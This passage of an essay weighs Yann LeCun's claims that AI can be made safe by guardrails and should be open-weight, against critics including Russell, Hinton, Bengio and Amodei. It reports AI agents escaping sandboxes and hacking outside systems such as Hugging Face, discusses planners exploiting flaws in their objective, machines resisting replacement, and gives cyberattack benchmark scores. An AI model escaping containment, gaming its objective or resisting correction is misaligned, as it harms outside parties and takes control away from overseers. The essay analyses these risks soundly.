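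The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports the examples of guardrails LeCun gave in an August 2025 post. They ranged from subservience to humans and empathy to rules such as not running people over, or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are* quotes the same post, in which he called guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". But if machines would have no tendency to take control, it is hard to see why anyone would need to build subservience into them. The proposal makes more sense as an answer to Russell than as part of the argument that intelligence is harmless by itself.

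### What remains unproven

A guardrail has to be a strict condition to do what LeCun promises. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a looser arrangement in his 2022 design, where the cost module produces a single number for the machine's "discomfort" and breaking a rule is one of the things that raise it. If a violation only adds to a total, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. By February 2026, LeCun wrote that the system "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints", in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), but that requirement does not specify how an engineer would enforce it.

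Even a strict guardrail checks only what the world model predicts. If the model fails to predict that a child will step into the road, a plan that hits the child will pass. Engineers working on JEPAs treat this as a problem. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) concludes that useful visual predictions and reliable checking of constraints are separate requirements. Its method allows for prediction errors and adds a shield that uses a backup plan to decide which proposed actions the robot may keep. *LeWAM* (2026) presents another planning system built with JEPAs and states that using it in the physical world requires independent safety mechanisms. Adding these safeguards is sensible, but the need for them means the planner isn't yet safe by design.

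The broad guardrails are harder still, because engineers can test whether a robot keeps its arm away from people, but there is no agreed way to measure empathy or subservience. Byrnes imagines training a network to score how happy nearby people look and how much they praise the machine. The machine could get a high score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin. Byrnes doesn't predict this particular outcome, but he worries that a machine searching for the best-scoring plan could find one that exploits a mistake in the score. He was guessing at what LeCun had in mind, since the 2022 paper covers the subject in a few phrases.

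Two of LeCun's requirements are also hard to combine. In 2019 he said that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever bad effects appear. In his 2022 paper he wrote that the built-in part of the objective must be closed to learning and outside modification, so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift. Its makers could presumably still replace that part in a new version, but the old version would have to let itself be replaced, and Russell's objection applies again.

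LeCun may solve these research problems, but today's most capable AI systems are built around language models, which he called "intrinsically unsafe" in his February 2026 post. His assurance to Le Point's readers therefore depends on developers adopting a different design before machines become powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Hinton's and Bengio's answers

Geoffrey Hinton does not think machines will stay obedient. Fortune (2025) reports that he considers it only a matter of time before AI becomes power-hungry enough to threaten people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep smarter machines permanently subservient would not work. He argued that the one familiar case of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and that researchers should therefore try to make machines care about people as well as make them smarter.

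LeCun said that Hinton's proposal to give machines a maternal instinct was a simplified version of his own. Both men think developers should build something like empathy into machines. LeCun also wants them to be subservient, but Hinton argues that a machine much cleverer than its owners will find a way around that. A machine that really cared about people would have no reason to look for one. However, nobody knows how to implement either proposal.

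In 2019, Yoshua Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution, and distanced himself from the Terminator scenarios in the media. He worried about a gradual increase in the power of companies, governments and perhaps AI systems. A more powerful agent can more easily exploit gaps in its objective, and does more damage when it does, which leaves society less time to react. Harari made much the same argument in Le Point, but Bengio made it as someone who builds these systems.

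By February 2026, Bengio was proposing that AI have no goals at all. As LeCun summarised it after an AI summit in Delhi, AI should only make predictions, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give it dangerous drives. A machine with no goal has no reason to protect itself. LeCun disagreed completely. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that language models are unsafe precisely because they have none and only imitate the people whose text they learned from.

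LeCun's objection goes too far, since predictions such as weather forecasts are useful. But people will want machines that act, and someone can always use a predictor to find which actions would achieve a goal and then have another program carry them out. Bengio's plan would need a way to prevent this, and LeCun's needs guardrails that work.

### The rogue agents of 2026

Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline slightly rearranges LeCun's words. In the 1 October interview, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and his "zero concerns" referred to that year's incidents with rogue agents. These agents had escaped closed test environments and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

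LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the closed environments, or sandboxes, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity.

This explanation may well be right, but it weakens LeCun's case against Russell. If the agents were only doing what people had asked, they broke into another company's systems without any wish to dominate. In 2019 LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes, but seven years later he was saying that some of the world's leading laboratories had built them badly. In his favour, the agents did not have the guardrails he recommends, people discovered the break-ins and could respond, and the incidents came nowhere near a permanent loss of control.

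Much of the interview was about people who worry about AI. LeCun called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" while discussing his links to effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. Forlini notes that Amodei denies being an adherent. LeCun also said that executives who warn that AI could kill everyone are frightening the public and hurting their own industry. All of these criticisms could be correct even if AI is dangerous.

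Three days later, the French daily Libération published a different kind of scepticism from Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at Inria, the French computer science institute. The interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. LeCun expects machines to surpass humans and says engineers can keep them safe, whereas Jordan regards "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term. He sees no harm in people speculating about it privately but thinks it does damage when it dominates public debate. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

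According to Jordan, Hinton reasons that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies can then pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. Jordan said none of these steps was credible. He was kinder about Bengio, who at least does practical work on safety. But doubting Hinton's steps only gives a reason to think superintelligence is far away or impossible, and has no bearing on whether people could control it if it arrived. LeCun is sure it will arrive, so he cannot use Jordan's objection.

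The two sceptics agree about the Hugging Face attack. Jordan called it bad engineering and said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. Yet he dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown as theatre. He may be right about their motives, but his comparison with chemistry also supports holding them to stricter rules.

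## Why LeCun wants AI to be open

LeCun wants rules too, but only for the products companies sell, not for research. He opposes rules that would stop developers from giving their models away. His two main arguments for openness in the Le Point debate were that outsiders need to be able to study AI systems and that no single company should control the assistants through which people will get most of their information.

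### What "open" means

The company behind a closed model keeps it on its own computers, and people use it through a website or a paid API. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model themselves. Open source, in the strict sense, also requires the training code and enough information about the data for someone else to rebuild the model. LeCun used "open" and "open source" interchangeably in Le Point, as much of the industry does.

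Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in summer 2026, is open in the weaker sense. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published the weights and code but only described how it collected the training data, so nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights also came with a restrictive commercial licence. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people who download it could not run it.

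### Letting outsiders look inside

When Grallet and Pons asked whether ChatGPT was dangerous for democracy, LeCun said it wasn't yet, but that it could become dangerous because it was closed, "so people cannot understand it, and researchers cannot research it".

He overstated this, since outsiders can learn a lot about a closed model by asking it questions and scoring the answers. But researchers who have the weights can also record what happens inside the network, retrain parts of it, and keep a copy that the company cannot change halfway through an experiment.

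In July 2025 LeCun added that open platforms have historically been safer because more people examine them, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). That is true of open-source software, where a programmer can find a faulty line, correct it and send users the fix. But nobody can find a faulty line among the trillions of parameters in an AI model, and copies already downloaded keep any flaw that researchers discover later. So openness makes it easier to find dangers in a model, but not necessarily to remove them.

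### The Wikipedia comparison

LeCun told Le Point that people would soon deal with the digital world mostly through intelligent agents, as in the film *Her*. He thought Wikipedia was the right model for such assistants, because people trust it for the editorial work that goes into keeping opinions in check. Future AI systems had to be open, he said, because they would "have to be crowdsourced by billions of people".

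Harari said that everything depended on who controlled AI. He imagined an assistant that earns its user's deep trust by serving them well 95% of the time, but occasionally nudges their politics in the direction its owners want. Openness helps against this, because researchers can test the assistant and users can switch to another. But Harari also feared that bad actors would flood public debate with bots that talk better than people. Openness makes this harder to stop, because nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded model the way a company can cut off a customer who misuses its closed one.

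Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article for all its readers, but someone who dislikes the answers of an open-weight model such as Kimi can change only their own copy. LeCun has since made much the same point about open-weight models in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the web page of a project he advises: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

### Free research, certified products

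LeCun told Grallet and Pons that AI products should be certified like any other technology on the market, but he saw no danger in the research itself. He also said that elected governments should decide what content is acceptable online, and he cited Facebook's appeal to them as an example of how slowly they act.

By LeCun's account, Facebook asked governments whether to remove content such as neo-Nazi propaganda and Holocaust denial because it did not think it had the legitimacy to decide for society. "And the answer was crickets", he said. The Trump administration cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech and left Facebook to decide. Only Emmanuel Macron's government in France engaged. LeCun worked for Facebook, and the story puts the company in a good light. The story also raises a doubt about his proposal, because governments that could not answer a question about Holocaust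 denial may struggle to certify AI.

LeCun's distinction between research and products doesn't account for the release of model weights. A laboratory can call a release research, but anyone can turn the model into a product the same day. Regulators could certify only finished products, but then private use of the model would go uncertified. They could instead test the model before its release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the second option. He wants mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed, before release, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). This is close to the certification LeCun asked for in Le Point, but the two men are bitterly opposed. In a post on 22 November 2026, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for years "so that open models would be made illegal" (quoted in Faisal, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario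 Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, 2026).

Amodei (2026) had already denied wanting a ban in *Our position on open-weights models*, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". LeCun's accusation therefore does not match Anthropic's stated policy. He could still reasonably worry that compulsory tests would cost more than a university can afford, or would require monitoring that is impossible once people have the weights.

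### Weights that nobody can recall

The post that provoked LeCun included a video of Amodei testifying to the US Senate in July 2023. Amodei explained that a company running its own model can watch how people use it, withdraw a user's access and change what the model will do. Once the company has released the weights, it can do none of these things.

No one raised this objection in the Le Point debate, but TIME put it to LeCun in January 2024. He replied that current models only repeated what anyone could find on Google, and cited a RAND study that, he said, had found they gave no real help to people looking for bioweapon recipes. He called future systems "a different story" and described the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that progress would be as fast as possible and criminals would always be behind.

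Past warnings about open models have sometimes been excessive. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared the model might be used to flood the internet with fake news. According to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, researchers at Cornell later found that the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size. Withholding the full model after releasing the smaller one therefore achieved little. However, unlike GPT-2, which could only write short texts, the models of 2026 can break into computers.

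Moonshot treated that ability as a danger when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and measured the effect. In the test, the model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must exploit the flaw to run arbitrary code. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. For comparison, Constantin (2026) gives the scores of two other open-weight models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

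| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal reduced the model's hacking ability, but only by about a sixth of what K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model on such material again. Moonshot's other safeguards had not been strong either. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 attempted cyberattacks when testers asked it to. It was still much weaker than the leading American models. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American model completed 28.5.

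Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old software for flaws. The first point is reasonable, because defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model that can exploit them. But this head start depends on the best models being closed. If every leading model were open, as LeCun hoped, attackers would get the same abilities at the same time as defenders.

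### Two forecasts from the debate

LeCun predicted in Le Point that future AI systems would not be closed and owned by a single company. In late 2026 the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are all closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. On one coding test, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3.1 Pro at 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

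LeCun set no date for his forecast, so it may still come true, but developments since 2023 do not support it. Even the open models each come from a single company, and billions of people have had no part in designing them. By July 2025 he was predicting, more cautiously, that two or three models would dominate and that one or two of them would be open. This allows for a closed model and fits the present situation better.

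LeCun also predicted that countries which design AI to control people would "inevitably fall behind", as he said the Ottoman Empire did after it prohibited printing. He thought something similar might happen to China, which was isolating itself from the rest of the field. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

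China's success shows that a state that censors information can stay near the front in AI, at least for a few years, so Harari was right to warn against assuming otherwise. It does not refute LeCun's broader belief that sharing research helps a country advance, because Chinese companies publish their models for the world to use. When DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released a strong open model in 2025, LeCun said, according to 凤凰网, that open source was catching up with closed source, rather than China with the United States. The leading closed models are still American, so censorship or American limits on the sale of advanced chips may have held China back.

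In his November 2026 attack on Amodei, LeCun used the Ottoman comparison again, this time against the head of an American company.

### From safety to sovereignty

In Le Point, LeCun defended openness mainly as a way to make AI safer and more trustworthy. He has since put more weight on culture and national independence. He told TIME in 2024 that people need a variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, he said that "governments should support open source AI", according to heise online's *Meta's head of AI*. In July 2026, he warned that if all information passes through a few American or Chinese assistants, "this is the end of local culture", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

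He also said there that no credible provider of open AI platforms remained in the West. His remedy is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a central site. The site merges them into a better model and returns it to the partners, who can adapt it to their own languages and laws. LeCun had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but that "didn't quite fly", he says in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

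The first trials, completed in September 2026, linked sites in India, Australia and the United States. The partners trained together without moving any training data, though halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. They had less success with culture, because training on local material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. If this persists, countries could own their models and still get assistants that behave much like everyone else's. The AI Alliance plans a small first model by the end of 2026. It will attempt one to rival the leading models only if it can find the computing power, data and money.

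In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its Mythos and Fable models after a US national-security order, which gave French audiences a reason to listen to LeCun. FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) describes how the cutoff fed the European debate about digital sovereignty. LeCun's suspicion of his American rivals is also common in French industry. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using a "marketing of fear" to keep competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

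No foreign government can switch off a model that a French company has already downloaded. This is a real advantage of open weights. It exists because nobody can take the weights back from anyone who has them, whether a hospital or a criminal, and that same fact worries Amodei.

### Who gains from openness

When LeCun spoke to Le Point in 2023, openness suited his employer, Meta. Meta made its money from advertising, so unlike OpenAI it did not need to sell access to a language model. Giving models away could attract outside developers and make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. In early 2024, Meta's policy was to release the weights of its most powerful language models, such as Llama 2.

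Meta still supports the principle of openness. *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) lists it among the companies that signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. But French Tech Journal describes Llama as fading, and LeCun's remark that all the credible open platforms are Chinese excludes Meta, his former employer.

AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, has different interests. It does not depend on selling language models, so free ones don't hurt it. French Tech Journal reports that about 40% of its investment comes from Europe. It is based in Paris, and in June 2026 the French economy ministry added it to the Next40, a list of the country's most innovative start-ups, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). European worries about dependence on America are therefore good for its business. Amodei's interest on the other side is equally obvious,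 because free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells.

LeCun still publishes research, including the October 2026 study with Balestriero. But a paper doesn't let outsiders examine a company's working system, which he said they couldn't do with ChatGPT. To meet the standard he set in Le Point, AMI Labs would have to release the weights of its world models, including any it builds for the power plants and drug factories he hopes to serve.
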